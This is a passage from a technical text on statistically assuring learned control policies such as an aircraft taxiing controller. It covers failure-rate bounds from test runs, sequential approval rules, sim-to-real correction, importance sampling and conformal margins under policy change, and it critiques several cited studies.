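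Unlike the other two studies, Diaz-Bone and colleagues looked separately at states the policy rarely visits. They froze a half-trained policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart and trained only the value networks, for two million steps. They then compared the networks' predictions with the average outcome of 16 runs from each of 120 chosen states, some common under the policy and some far from those it normally visits.

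Each member of their ensemble adds a fixed random function to its output, so the members keep disagreeing where there are no data. Ordinary TD learning mixed this random function into the reward signal, and the resulting uncertainty was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar states. Training the two parts separately gave low uncertainty in familiar states and high uncertainty elsewhere. But both methods predicted values poorly in parts of the rarely visited region, and a band of one standard deviation did not always contain the reference value.

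Even when uncertainty is high in the right places, it does not measure the error. On eight ordinary regression datasets, their method was better than a plain ensemble at picking out unfamiliar inputs with large errors, scoring 0.84 against 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.18 with the size of the error, compared with 0.30 for the plain ensemble.

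Calibration on visited states gives little information about unvisited states because the training data barely constrain the values there, as in the chain with the untried action. If a policy stays close to the centreline, the engineer therefore has to start simulated runs 3 m away from it, at several speeds and headings, and calculate calibration separately for those runs. The starting states should be ones that a gust, a skid or a sensor fault could produce, with matching wheel angles and actuator positions, because a simulator can also start from states that no aircraft could reach.

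## Testing a frozen policy by running it

Checking a value network already requires running the frozen policy to the end from many starting states. For a claim about the whole policy, an engineer can ignore the network's predictions and count the runs that fail the written requirement. If the starting conditions and disturbances come from the operating distribution, the count shows how high the failure probability could be.

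Testing a frozen policy by running it requires no list of correct actions and no access to the network's internals. The statistics require only a verdict on each run, so a controller can be assured statistically even without labels. The drawback is that the method takes many runs.

### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose that every run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The number of failures k in n runs then has a binomial distribution:

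Pr(k failures) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With no failures this is just (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy that fails in 26 per cent of runs still has a 5 per cent chance of getting through ten runs without a failure, so ten clean runs rule out very little.

The Bayesian version starts with a prior distribution for the success probability θ = 1 − p. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S safe runs and F failures, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

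θ ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

If all n runs were safe, the posterior probability that θ lies below x is xⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.05^(1/(n+1)). For 10 safe runs out of 10 the bound is about 0.76, and for 200 out of 200 it is about 0.985, although the observed success rate is 100 per cent in both cases.

The uniform prior has the same effect as one extra clean run, so the two approaches give almost the same number here. A stronger prior can raise the lower bound much more. A prior equivalent to 10,000 imaginary clean runs gives a lower bound of 0.9997 before any testing, so an assessor should ask what evidence supports it.

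For larger n, if no run fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of taxiing. A hundred processors running at real-time speed could simulate it in about six days, but it is impractical on a real runway. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.74/n, and the engineer needs about 474,000 runs.

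To have a good chance of passing, the policy also has to be much safer than required. A policy that fails once in 200,000 runs is twice as safe as required, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. For a policy that fails once in a million runs, the chance is 74 per cent.

Testing a policy can easily take more runs than training it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. Training took fewer than 300,000 runs, and the median policy then fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall.

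### Counting runs and not time steps

A hundred runs of 500 steps each give 100 independent data points, not 50,000, because all the steps in a run share the same starting position, wind and tyre grip. Successive camera frames from one taxi run don't count as separate cases for the same reason.

Suppose that 2 runs out of 100 spend all 500 steps outside the limit. Then 1,000 of the 50,000 steps are bad, which is 2 per cent. Treating the steps as independent gives a standard error of 0.06 percentage points. The correct figure, based on 100 runs, is 1.4 percentage points, about 22 (√500) times as large.

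Whole runs can depend on each other too, as they did when Prasad's simulator reused its random numbers. On hardware, a motor that heats up in one trial may behave differently in the next. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) switched their robot arm off and on again between trials and let it cool for at least a minute.

### The landing controllers

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, applied the Beta posterior to policies that land an aircraft-like vehicle in a simulator. A landing counts as safe only if it meets all of these conditions at touchdown, in the simulator's units:

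- the position is within 0.20 of the target
- the vertical speed is at most 0.15
- the pitch angle is at most 0.10
- the horizontal speed is within 0.15 of its target
- the contact reading of each of the two landing legs is at least 0.50

The requirement is a success probability of at least 0.95 under random starting conditions, sensor noise and other disturbances. After each run, Jiang and Yang compute the approval probability

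q = Pr(θ ≥ 0.95 | results so far)

from the Beta posterior with a uniform prior. They approve the policy if q reaches 0.95, reject it if q falls to 0.05, and otherwise continue. They make no decision before run 30 and stop at run 100 in any case.

The policies were trained with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and SAC (soft actor-critic), and copies were frozen at different stages of training. Only runs made after freezing counted as evidence.

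| Policy (millions of training steps) | Safe landings | Final q | Run at which testing stopped | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 | 41.3% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 2 | 89.8% | 0.0123 | 32 | Reject |
| PPO, 3 | 82.1% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 4 | 78.9% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 5 | 79.4% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 6 | 88.6% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO, 7 | 94.1% | 0.2415 | 100 | Undecided |
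| PPO, 8 | 87.2% | 0.0005 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO, 9 | 88.9% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO, 10 | 95.7% | 0.5729 | 100 | Undecided |
| SAC, 1 | 88.0% | 0.0016 | 30 | Reject |
| SAC, 2 | 99.0% | 0.9645 | 74 | Approve |

The probability that the true success rate of the PPO policy with 10 million steps meets the required 95 per cent is only 0.57, although its observed rate of 95.7 per cent would pass a simple comparison. The rule saved effort on the bad policies, rejecting nine of the twelve within 32 runs.

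More training sometimes made landings less safe. The share of safe landings fell from 89.8 to 78.9 per cent between 2 and 4 million steps, and from 94.1 to 87.2 per cent between 7 and 8 million. Jiang and Yang report that reward generally rose during training and that some runs with high rewards still ended in unsafe touchdowns, which fits the earlier point that reward is a poor reference for safety. However, the policy at 8 million steps did not necessarily have a higher reward than the one at 7 million, since more training doesn't always increase reward.

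The table reports approval at run 74, which can't be right. Under the paper's formula, a policy can gain approval within 100 runs only at run 58, if it has had no failures, or at run 92, if it has had one. The policy still qualifies for approval, because 99 safe landings out of 100 give q = 0.9645.

The rule often fails to approve good policies. A policy with a true success rate of 97 per cent, which is above the requirement, has only about a 28 per cent chance of approval within 100 runs. The rule also approves borderline policies slightly more often than its 95 per cent threshold suggests. A policy with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of approval, because it gets more than one opportunity to pass. Jiang and Yang leave the measurement of such error rates for later work.

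The simulator is deliberately simple, with two dimensions and no realistic aerodynamics, so the approved policy is not a candidate for a real aircraft. The useful result is the approval rule, which would work the same way with a better simulator.

### Stopping at any time

An engineer can check the results after every run and still keep the chance of a wrong approval below 5 per cent. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes how to do this with imaginary bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis that the success rate is only 0.95. Each safe run multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.05λ, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.95λ. The gambler must choose the bet size λ before each run.

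If the policy's success rate is 0.95, the bet is fair, and if it is lower, the gambler loses on average. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20, no matter how often the engineer checks the results. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the success rate is above 0.95.

With λ = 1, each safe run multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and 62 safe runs without a failure are enough for approval, only four more than under Jiang and Yang's rule. But a single failure leaves the gambler with a twentieth of the money, and approval then takes 124 runs in total. With λ = 0.8, approval takes 77 runs without a failure, or 114 with one. The smaller bet is better for a policy that will probably fail once or twice.

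Chen and Weng use simulators to choose the bet size for real-world trials. A good simulator shortens the test and a bad one lengthens it, but the 1 in 20 limit holds either way if the real runs are independent and have the same average success rate.

### What the bound depends on

A failure-rate bound from 300,000 runs without a failure applies to the distribution of conditions that the engineer drew the runs from. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues call this distribution the operational profile and include it explicitly in their reliability model, because reliability depends on how people use a system. Suppose a taxiing policy fails in 1 run out of 1,000 on dry runways and 1 out of 20 on wet ones. If 2 per cent of the test runs are wet, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 500. At an airport where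 20 per cent of runs are wet, the rate is about 1 in 90. An engineer who reports the dry and wet results separately can calculate the new rate without more tests.

The team also must not have used the tests to design the policy. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to assess reliability from testing to find faults. A team that retrains its policy after each failure and repeats the same scenarios until all of them pass has been testing to find faults, and the final clean record mostly shows that the policy can handle those scenarios. Choosing among many policies creates a similar problem. If 20 policies each fail once in 1,000 runs on average, each has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without failing, and there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them will. The team would then report that policy's failure rate as lower than 1 in 1,000. The tests may not even distinguish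 between the candidates. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid policy by random testing, 36 never failed.

The simulator's fidelity is the hardest of these conditions to check. *SimFoundry* (2026) compares success rates for robot arms in the real world and in simulation. On a dish-stacking task, one policy succeeded in 100 per cent of real trials and 34 per cent of simulated ones, another in 100 and 64 per cent, and another in 40 and 0 per cent. The correlation across these policies was 0.88. A high correlation means that the simulator can help to choose between policies, but it gives little information about the failure rate of any one of them. Here the simulator was too pessimistic, which is the safer error, but other simulators may be too optimistic.

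Similar work reports widely varying correlations between simulated and real performance. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897 with a carefully matched simulator. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that the correlation was still poor for general-purpose robot policies, and improved it by briefly training the policies on simulated demonstrations. That may be fine for comparing research models, but it can't be used for assurance, because the extra training produces a different policy from the one that needs approval.

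### Combining simulated runs with a few real ones

A small number of real runs can correct the simulator's average error. The engineer repeats each real run in the simulator under matching conditions, so that the results form pairs, and then computes

estimate = average of many simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs, and in the paired runs it succeeds 92 per cent of the time in simulation and 84 per cent in reality. The simulator overstates success by 8 percentage points in the paired runs, so the estimate of the real success rate is 90 − 8 = 82 per cent. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong. The simulator helps more if the same runs tend to succeed in both simulation and reality.

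Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They used 60 real evaluations, each paired with a simulated one, and up to 700 further simulated evaluations. The correlation between paired real and simulated scores was 0.72, and adding the simulations narrowed the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed about a quarter fewer hardware trials than hardware alone would have needed for the same width. With another policy and a correlation of 0.59, it saved about a fifth. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit.

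Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by an adjustable factor, which protects the estimate from a useless simulator. With n pairs, k further simulated runs and a correlation of ρ, the best factor reduces the variance of the estimate to

(1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) × (variance from the real runs alone)

Even unlimited simulation can't reduce the variance below 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, simulation can remove up to 81 per cent of the variance, but with a correlation of 0.5 it can remove at most 25 per cent.

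For self-driving cars at intersections, the correlation between real and simulated distances to the nearest other vehicle was 0.995, and 138 real samples combined with 781 simulated ones estimated the average distance as precisely as 807 real samples. But for a four-legged robot with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by less than half a per cent.

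Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the robot's 200 pairs to learn to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62 and lowered the variance by about 6 per cent. They write that the same result would otherwise have taken 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the 50 pairs used for learning. Adding about 12 real tests to the 200 would also lower the variance by 6 per cent.

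All these experiments estimate averages, and rare failures are much harder. For any starting condition,

Pr(real run fails) ≤ Pr(simulated run fails) + Pr(real run fails but simulated run doesn't)

If 300,000 simulated runs produce no failures, the simulated failure rate is at most about 1 in 100,000. But if the engineer has only 60 pairs, and no real run failed, the last term could still be as high as 3/60, or 5 per cent, and more simulation would not reduce it. A claim of 1 in 100,000 for the real aircraft therefore needs either a vast number of real runs or an argument from physics and measurement that the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause failures.

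### Searching for rare failures

Most of the computing time in random runs goes to situations that the policy handles easily. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) separates finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability. A search that is excellent at finding failures can still estimate their probability poorly.

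Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures from starting conditions. Their final policies failed too rarely to provide training examples, so they used failures recorded earlier in training, when the policies were weaker. For each test run, they drew many starting conditions and ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk of failure. This search typically found a crash within 5 runs for a driving policy, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 runs instead of 110,000. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that search also found failures of a commercial autonomous truck system in situations where random testing had found none.

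The share of failures in such a search greatly overstates the risk, because the engineer has picked the dangerous cases. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each run. If p(x) is the probability of condition x in operation and q(x) its probability in the search, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) · cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is right on average as long as the search gives some chance to every condition that could lead to a failure.

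Suppose that 1 per cent of real runs are on wet runways, but the engineer makes half of 1,000 test runs wet. Each wet run then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each dry run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 25 wet runs and no dry runs fail, the raw failure rate is 2.5 per cent and the weighted rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 2,000. A single dry failure would have added 1.98/1,000 and made the weighted rate about five times as high. The engineer has learned much more about wet runways than about the dry ones, which make up 99 per cent of operations.

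Good predictions greatly reduce the number of runs needed. To estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 weighted runs instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The method relies on the final policy failing in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. If training has removed the old failures and introduced a new one, the weighted runs may concentrate on the wrong situations.

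Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show how badly this can go. They estimated failure rates of between 2 and 7 in 100,000 for four simulated systems, using 50,000 runs per estimate, and took ten million random runs as the truth. One system was a pendulum that could fall to the left or the right. A standard search method found falls in only one direction, and its estimates were on average 54 per cent too low. Another method was 91 per cent too low on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and on a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. Their own method, which adapts the disturbances to the current state, had average errors of 2 to 6 per cent. (The ten million runs contained only about 200 pendulum failures, so the true rate is itself uncertain by about 7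 per cent.)

Underestimates like these can occur even when the weighting formula is correct. If each run of the search has a one in a million chance of producing a fall to the left, almost every set of 50,000 runs will contain none, and the estimate will be too low. Very occasionally a set will contain one with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high. The average estimate over all possible sets is correct, but the engineer has only one set. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the same problem in an example with three failure regions, where a search can easily overlook the third.

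Mixing ordinary random runs into the search is a partial remedy. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a mixture to keep every scenario possible when it tests a walking robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs. If 10 per cent of the runs come straight from the operating distribution, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how far a single unexpected failure can dominate the estimate. The mixture matters more when the search changes the disturbance at every step, because the weight of a run is then the product of the weights of its steps. A weight of 1.1 at each of 200 steps gives the run a weight of almost 200 million.

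### Planning the test

The steering policy had to stay within 2 m of the centreline and reach the holding point in time in at least 99.9 per cent of runs. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer can choose between several test plans. The last column gives the chance that a policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will pass each plan.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed (about) | Chance of passing |
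|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

1. Start from the written requirement and the operating distribution, and state how often each kind of weather occurs. If some conditions are rare but dangerous, give them their own requirement and their own runs.

2. Search for failures before the final test, fix what the search finds, and then freeze the policy. Runs from the search, and runs of earlier versions, don't count towards the total. (Reusing evidence from another policy takes extra assumptions, which the next section covers.)

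3. Choose the confidence level. At 99 per cent, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6, so a test without failures takes about half as many runs again. For a Bayesian bound, state the prior and show how the result changes with a uniform one.

4. Choose the number of runs and of allowed failures together. Allowing no failures gives the shortest test, but a good policy then has about a one in four chance of failing it. In simulation, where runs are cheap, the plan with two allowed failures is usually the better choice.

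5. Set aside a budget for real runs and pair each with a simulated one. Three hundred clean real runs would limit the real failure rate to about 1 per cent. This is far from 0.1 per cent, so the assurance case has to say what else supports the simulator.

6. Fix the stopping rule before the first run. Either complete the planned number, or use the betting method with a bet size chosen in advance. Extending a test because it has nearly passed isn't allowed under a fixed plan. If the policy fails and the team retrains it, the count goes back to zero, with new scenarios.

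## Reusing evidence when the policy changes the data

Resetting the count to zero after every retraining is expensive, especially for runs on a real runway. A team with 300 clean real runs of its old policy will want to count them towards the new one.

Reusing evidence would be easy for the camera network, because the old test pictures stay valid and the engineer only has to compute new errors on them. A recorded taxi run is harder to reuse because the old policy's commands produced it. After the first command that the new policy would have given differently, the record no longer shows what would have happened under the new policy.

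Policy-induced shift is the change in the data caused by a change in the policy. Suppose the old policy taxis an aircraft at 5 m per second and the new one at 8. Three thousand clean runs at 5 m per second give no information about skidding at 8, however carefully the engineer recorded them. The written requirement, the starting positions and the wind records can still be reused, since they don't depend on the policy.

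Some verdicts carry over too. If both policies always give the same command for the same input, and the new one agrees with the old one at every step of a recorded run, it would have produced that run itself. Therefore

Pr(new policy fails) ≤ Pr(old policy fails) + Pr(the policies disagree somewhere in the old policy's run)

This is useful for small repairs. Suppose an engineer changes how the policy behaves in thick fog and feeds the inputs from 3,000 old simulated runs to the new version. If its commands differ from the old version's in only 30 runs, the engineer needs to simulate only those 30 again, with the same disturbances, and the other 2,970 verdicts still hold. But retraining a network usually changes every command slightly, so the policies disagree in every run and the bound is useless. Ignoring differences below a hundredth of a degree isn't safe without further argument, because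 a small difference early in a run can grow.

### Why conformal guarantees break

Conformal guarantees require exchangeable data, and a change of policy breaks this condition. If 99 runs come from the old policy and the hundredth from a policy that swings wide in bends, the hundredth is more likely than any of the others to have the largest error. A nominal 90 per cent interval can then have any coverage.

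Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated an extreme case with a car and a pedestrian. The car's planner predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight on, and it keeps the car away from a circle around each predicted position. But the pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, so the car's route affects how wrong the prediction is. A radius of about 0.54, calibrated once and then left alone, should have contained 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths and contained almost none. (A path outside the circle isn't necessarily a collision, since the pedestrian is moving away from the car.)

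### Weighting old runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy, the target, would perform from data that another policy, the logging policy, produced. The basic method is importance weighting, which the previous section used to correct for testing too often on wet runways. The probability of a complete run under a policy π is

p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

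The terms in p describe the starting conditions and the physics, which are the same for both policies. They cancel when one divides the target's probability by the logging policy's, and this leaves the weight

w = Π π_target(aₜ | sₜ) / π_logging(aₜ | sₜ)

where the product runs over all the steps. The estimated return of the target policy is then

(1/n) · Σ wᵢGᵢ

where Gᵢ is the return of logged run i. The engineer needs no model of the aircraft, only the probabilities that the two policies give to the recorded commands.

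Multiplying the probability ratios across many steps can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the logging policy chooses left or right with probability 0.5 at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always chooses left. Only a logged run with 20 lefts matches the target, which happens with probability 0.5²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Such a run has a weight of 1,048,576, and all others have a weight of 0. With 10,000 logged runs, there is a 99 per cent chance that none matches and the estimated success probability is 0. If one run matches and was successful, the estimate is about 105, although a probability can't exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but it then depends entirely on the result of that one run.

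Reweighting works better when the target policy is similar to the logging policy, but it still fails over long runs. If the target chooses left with probability 0.6 and the logging policy does so with probability 0.5, the average squared weight grows by a factor of only 1.04 per step. Dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight gives a rough effective sample size. For 10,000 logged runs, this is about 4,600 after 20 steps but only 4 after 200. A three-minute taxi run with ten commands per second has 1,800 steps.

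Weighting also needs overlap: the logging policy must give some probability to every action the target policy might take. Frozen steering policies usually lack it. If the old policy always commands 3.0 degrees in some state and the new one always commands 3.1, no old run contains the new command in that state. The engineer can create overlap by adding small random variations to both policies' commands and recording the probabilities. If the variations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 degree, commands that differ by 0.2 degrees again give a factor of about 1.04 per step. But the variations make the aircraft steer slightly worse, and the result applies to the new policy with the variations included.

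There must also be no hidden causes, which are unrecorded factors that influenced both the action and the result. Suppose the log comes from human pilots who slowed down when they saw standing water, and nobody recorded the water. Slow taxiing will then be correlated with skids in the data, and the weighted estimate will make a slow policy look dangerous. This is less of a worry when the logging policy is a network, because its inputs are known if the engineer has stored them all.

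### Models and doubly robust estimates

A model-based estimator avoids the product of weights. The engineer fits a model of the aircraft's motion to the old data and simulates the new policy in that model. The model can simulate twenty left actions in a row, as long as the data contain enough left actions in the relevant states for it to learn their effect. If the new policy goes 3 m from the centreline and the old one never did, the model has to extrapolate, and the estimate can be wrong even if its variance is low.

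A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted data to correct it:

V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ wₜ · (Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))

Here V and Q are the predicted values for the new policy, and wₜ is the product of the probability ratios up to and including step t. The bracketed term is the prediction error at that step. The engineer averages the full expression over the logged runs.

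Suppose there is a single decision, and the model predicts that going left succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while the logged runs that went left succeeded 86 per cent of the time. Half the runs went left, each with a weight of 2, so the average correction is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.04) = −0.04, and the estimate becomes 86 per cent. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. When the model is right, the correction averages zero even if the weights are wrong, and when the weights are right, the correction removes the model's error on average.

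This protection weakens over many steps. In the example with 20 lefts and 10,000 runs, about 5,000 runs still match the target after the first step, about 10 after the tenth, and probably none after the fifteenth. Once no runs match, the estimate relies on the model alone.

| Estimator | What has to hold | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Overlap, known action probabilities, no hidden causes | A few runs carry nearly all the weight |
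| Model-based | An accurate model wherever the new policy goes, no hidden causes | The model extrapolates without any sign of trouble |
| Doubly robust | Overlap, no hidden causes, and either correct weights or a correct model | Late steps depend on the model alone |

### Intervals for the return of a new policy

These estimators give an average return. To predict the range of returns, Gan and colleagues extended the method described earlier, which approximates the full return by combining k recorded rewards with a draw from a learned distribution. For a new policy, they weight the k recorded steps and the first state of each fragment. The first state needs a weight because a fragment from the middle of a run starts in a different kind of state from a new run. The later steps need no weights because Gan and colleagues train the learned distribution to represent the new policy.

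The construction goes as follows:

1. Train the return distribution on one part of the logged data.
2. From the other part, draw fragments of k steps with probabilities proportional to their weights, so that fragments typical of the new policy come up more often.
3. Calculate the gap between each fragment's return and the predicted average, and take the usual conformal quantile of the gaps.
4. Repeat the draw 50 or 100 times and combine the intervals.

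The method draws fragments because standard weighted conformal prediction requires the weight of the new run, which depends on commands the policy hasn't given yet. In the main comparison, the combination rule keeps every value that lies in at least a fifth of the intervals, each of which has a target coverage of 92 per cent. The rule excludes a return only if at least 80 per cent of the intervals miss it. Since each interval misses 8 per cent of the time, this can happen in at most 10 per cent of cases (0.08/0.8).

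The guarantee holds in the limit of a large calibration set. As before, errors in the learned distribution lower the guaranteed coverage. It now also drops by half the average error in the weights, so weights that are off by 0.1 on average can lower coverage by 5 percentage points. Gan and colleagues also assume overlap at every state and a smooth distribution of returns. Returns of 1 for success and 0 for failure don't have a smooth distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover the pass-or-fail verdicts that an assurance case normally needs.

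On their problem with two states, the intervals for a new policy came close to the 90 per cent target or exceeded it:

| Recorded steps k | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 8.13 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 8.47 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 8.90 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 9.26 |

They recommend setting k to 2 or 3. In a 20-step version of the problem, their intervals also had better coverage and width than those of an earlier method by Foffano, Russo and Proutiere that weights whole trajectories.

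However, the new policy was very similar to the old one. It left the first state with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the second with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. The average squared weight grows by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.06 per step, so five steps of weighting reduce the effective sample size by about a quarter at most. Coverage was again near 90 per cent on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, with γ = 0.99. That is encouraging for longer tasks. But the return distribution for Mountain Car apparently came from simulated runs of the new policy, and an engineer who could make such runs would have little need for the old data.

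### Enlarging an old threshold

Instead of reweighting old errors, an engineer can keep the old threshold and add an allowance for the change of policy. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this for controllers with a control barrier function. This is a formula h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the taxiing aircraft, h could be the distance remaining to the 2 m limit. A filter changes each command as little as possible so that

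predicted rate of change of h ≥ −c·h + r

The term −c·h lets the aircraft approach the limit, but more slowly as it gets closer. The margin r allows for error in the prediction model and must be at least as large as that error. The filter can correct the output of a learned policy, as it does in one of their tests with a quadcopter policy trained by reinforcement learning.

An engineer can use split conformal prediction to choose the margin r by recording the largest model error in each of several hundred runs and taking, say, the 90 per cent threshold. But a filter with the new margin gives different commands, which take the aircraft to different places, where the model error may be different.

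They construct an example in which this makes every run unsafe. A quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and has to stay above 0. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, the command, but its real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The old policy always commands −0.3, which pushes x up, and every two-second run is safe. The 90 per cent threshold for the model error is 1.34. With this margin and c = 0.5, the filter commands 1.34 − 0.5x, which is always at least 0.84. Positive commands push x down, and every run leaves the safe region within 1.2 seconds. The model error also exceeds 1.34 in every run. Few engineers would use a model with the wrong sign, but the calibration was done correctly and did not reveal the problem.

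To prevent this, they require a bound M on how far the policy change can raise the error from any given starting condition:

error under the new policy ≤ error under the old policy + M

If the error is below q in at least 90 per cent of runs under the old policy, it is below q + M in at least 90 per cent of runs under the new policy. If q is 0.40 m per second and M is 0.05 m per second, the new margin would be 0.45 m per second.

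The new margin is itself part of the new policy, so M depends on it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that M is at most κ times the change in the margin, and solve

r_new = q + κ · |r_new − r_old|

Suppose the current margin is 0.50, new runs under it give q = 0.38, and κ is 0.5. The next margin is then (0.38 + 0.5 × 0.50)/1.5 = 0.42, which is 0.38 plus an allowance of 0.04. If the runs give q = 0.56 instead, the margin must grow to 0.62. With the same q and κ = 0.9, it must grow to 1.10. With κ = 1 or more, the equation has no solution because every increase in the margin requires an even larger one.

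They also correct for the size of the calibration set. For 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence from 200 runs, their formula takes the 198th smallest error, whereas the ordinary method would take the 181st. The formula is overly conservative at high coverage targets. For 99.9 per cent coverage, it needs about 1.5 million runs for each policy, while an exact binomial calculation would need about 3,000. A direct test of the new policy would also need about 3,000 runs, provided none failed.

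### Where the allowance comes from

Everything depends on M, and so on κ. The paper derives κ from Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how fast an output can change with its input. The derivation needs such limits for the controller, the model and the real system. Two runs from the same starting point drift apart when their policies differ, and the bound on their distance grows in proportion to

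(e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ

where T is the length of the run and Λ combines the sensitivity of the physics with that of the controller. With Λ = 1 per second, e^(ΛT) is about 150 for a run of five seconds. For a three-minute taxi run it has 79 digits. The real system's constants are also unknown, since an engineer who knew the physics well enough to state them would have less need of a conformal margin.

In the experiments, κ is 0.8 for a pendulum, 0.3 for a maze and 0.6 for the quadcopter, and the paper gives no derivation for these values. In the maze, the basic steering law changes its command by 0.6 for each unit of position, and the runs last 12 seconds. This alone makes e^(ΛT) at least about 1,300, so the formula can hardly have produced 0.3. The true sensitivity may well be that low, because steering towards a goal brings runs together, while the formula treats every reaction of the controller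 as driving them apart. But κ = 0.3 then needs support other than the formula.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data. An engineer could run pairs of policies from the same starting conditions and measure how much the error changes. The largest change in a sample can be smaller than the largest possible change, so the estimate needs its own confidence level. The estimate also requires running several policies, which reduces the saving from reusing evidence.

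The maze has 17 round obstacles, and a disturbance turns the vehicle's motion near them. After 20 rounds of updating, with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs in each, the results were:

| Method | Final margin | Runs with error below the margin | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each round, no allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
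| Recalibrate each round, with allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the method with the allowance met the 90 per cent coverage target. The margins differ by just 6 per cent, so here a small change in the policy or the margin has a large effect on coverage. Collision counts did not differ between the three methods with a margin. On the pendulum, calibrating once was enough, with 98 per cent coverage.

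The quadcopter is the most similar case to the taxiing aircraft because its policy, trained by reinforcement learning, is frozen and only the filter changes. A larger margin made the quadcopter brake and stop more often near obstacles, and these abrupt speed changes increased the model error. With the margin from a single calibration, 0.671, it got stuck on the way. A generous margin is therefore not always cautious, because it can increase the error it is meant to cover.

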